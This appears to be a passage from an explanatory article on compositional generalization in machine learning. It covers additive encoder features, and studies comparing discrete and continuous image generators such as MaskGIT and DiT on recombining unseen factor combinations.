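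The paper's result depends heavily on its requirement of equal probabilities. Suppose an encoder puts the red circle at (0, 0), the red square at (0, 1), the blue circle at (1, 0) and the blue square at (1.2, 1.2). These features aren't additive, since the blue square would then be at (1, 1). Yet if we train classifiers on any three of the points, placing each boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, they label the fourth correctly. The choice of points changes only where the boundaries fall. So recombination can succeed without exact sums, and the word "requires" in the paper's title holds only if success includes equal probabilities.

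A looser relationship appears in real encoders. Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations in three datasets and tested the classifiers on other combinations. Encoders whose features were closer to sums were more accurate on new combinations. The sums accounted for 40–60% of the variation in the relevant features of pretrained encoders, compared with 12–42% for a baseline with random weights. The directions for different factors were also closer to perpendicular in the pretrained encoders.

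This correlation doesn't show that either property causes the other. More varied pretraining data, for example, may both bring an encoder's features closer to sums and make it more accurate. The split may also be easier than it sounds, because with six factors of ten values each, a combination has 54 neighbours that differ from it in one factor, and about five of them would be in a random 10% sample. However, the correlation persisted when the training share was as low as 0.1%, where a new combination would usually have no such neighbour in the training set.

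### The same combinations with different training goals

In the sprite experiment of Wiedemer and colleagues, one network succeeded where another trained on the same combinations failed, because it had the right way of combining sprites built in. The layout of the data therefore didn't determine the outcome by itself. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast between image generators that had no such knowledge built in.

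One of their tests uses photographs of faces that vary in gender, hair colour and smile. Each factor has two values, and the generators train on four of the eight combinations. Farid and colleagues distinguish new combinations that differ from the nearest seen one by a single factor from those that differ by two. A new combination can differ by two only if the four seen combinations form the cross layout again, with a base and the three combinations that each change one factor of it.

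The main comparison is between two well-known designs, MaskGIT and DiT. MaskGIT hides parts of a picture and predicts which entry from a fixed list of codes belongs in each. DiT is a *diffusion* model, which learns to turn noise into a picture by making small adjustments to continuous numbers. DiT could produce the new combinations, while MaskGIT often produced distorted pictures. To find out why, Farid and colleagues also tested two intermediate designs.

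| Generator | Hides parts of the picture | What it predicts | Two-factor combinations of simple shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaskGIT | yes | an entry from a list | weak |
| GIVT | yes | continuous numbers, by a mixture of bell curves | much better |
| MAR | yes | continuous numbers, by diffusion | slightly better than GIVT |
| DiT | no | continuous numbers, by diffusion | strong |

The largest improvement came with the switch from a list to continuous numbers. How the pictures were compressed made little difference to the result. Adding a second, continuous training goal to MaskGIT also improved its recombination, though it still did worse than the models that use continuous numbers.

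It is uncertain why continuous outputs help. Farid and colleagues suspect that they make it easier for a network to keep the factors separate, but say they can't yet verify this. A generator that predicts continuous numbers also receives them as input, so the switch changes both the inputs and the outputs.

The descriptions that accompanied the training pictures also mattered. DiT did best when they gave the exact value of every factor, such as the precise hue, and was less reliable when they reduced each value to one of two labels. When Farid and colleagues left out each factor's value 10% of the time, the model failed on several new combinations, even though the descriptions in the test were complete. The pictures could cover the same combinations in all these conditions, so no test of position would detect this influence either.

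They also looked for this effect beyond simple pictures, in driving videos with two combinations of time of day and turning direction held out. A continuous generator produced the right combination between 2.5 and just over 3 times as often as a discrete one, but neither did so very often. Both generators had to infer the factors from the preceding frames alone.

In a card game, a small Llama model from 2024 learned two rules separately and then had to apply both, so only the combination was new. It solved 4.9% of the problems when it reasoned in words and 12.3% when its intermediate steps were continuous vectors. This test is weaker evidence about training goals than the image experiments, because continuous reasoning steps are only loosely comparable to continuous pictures.
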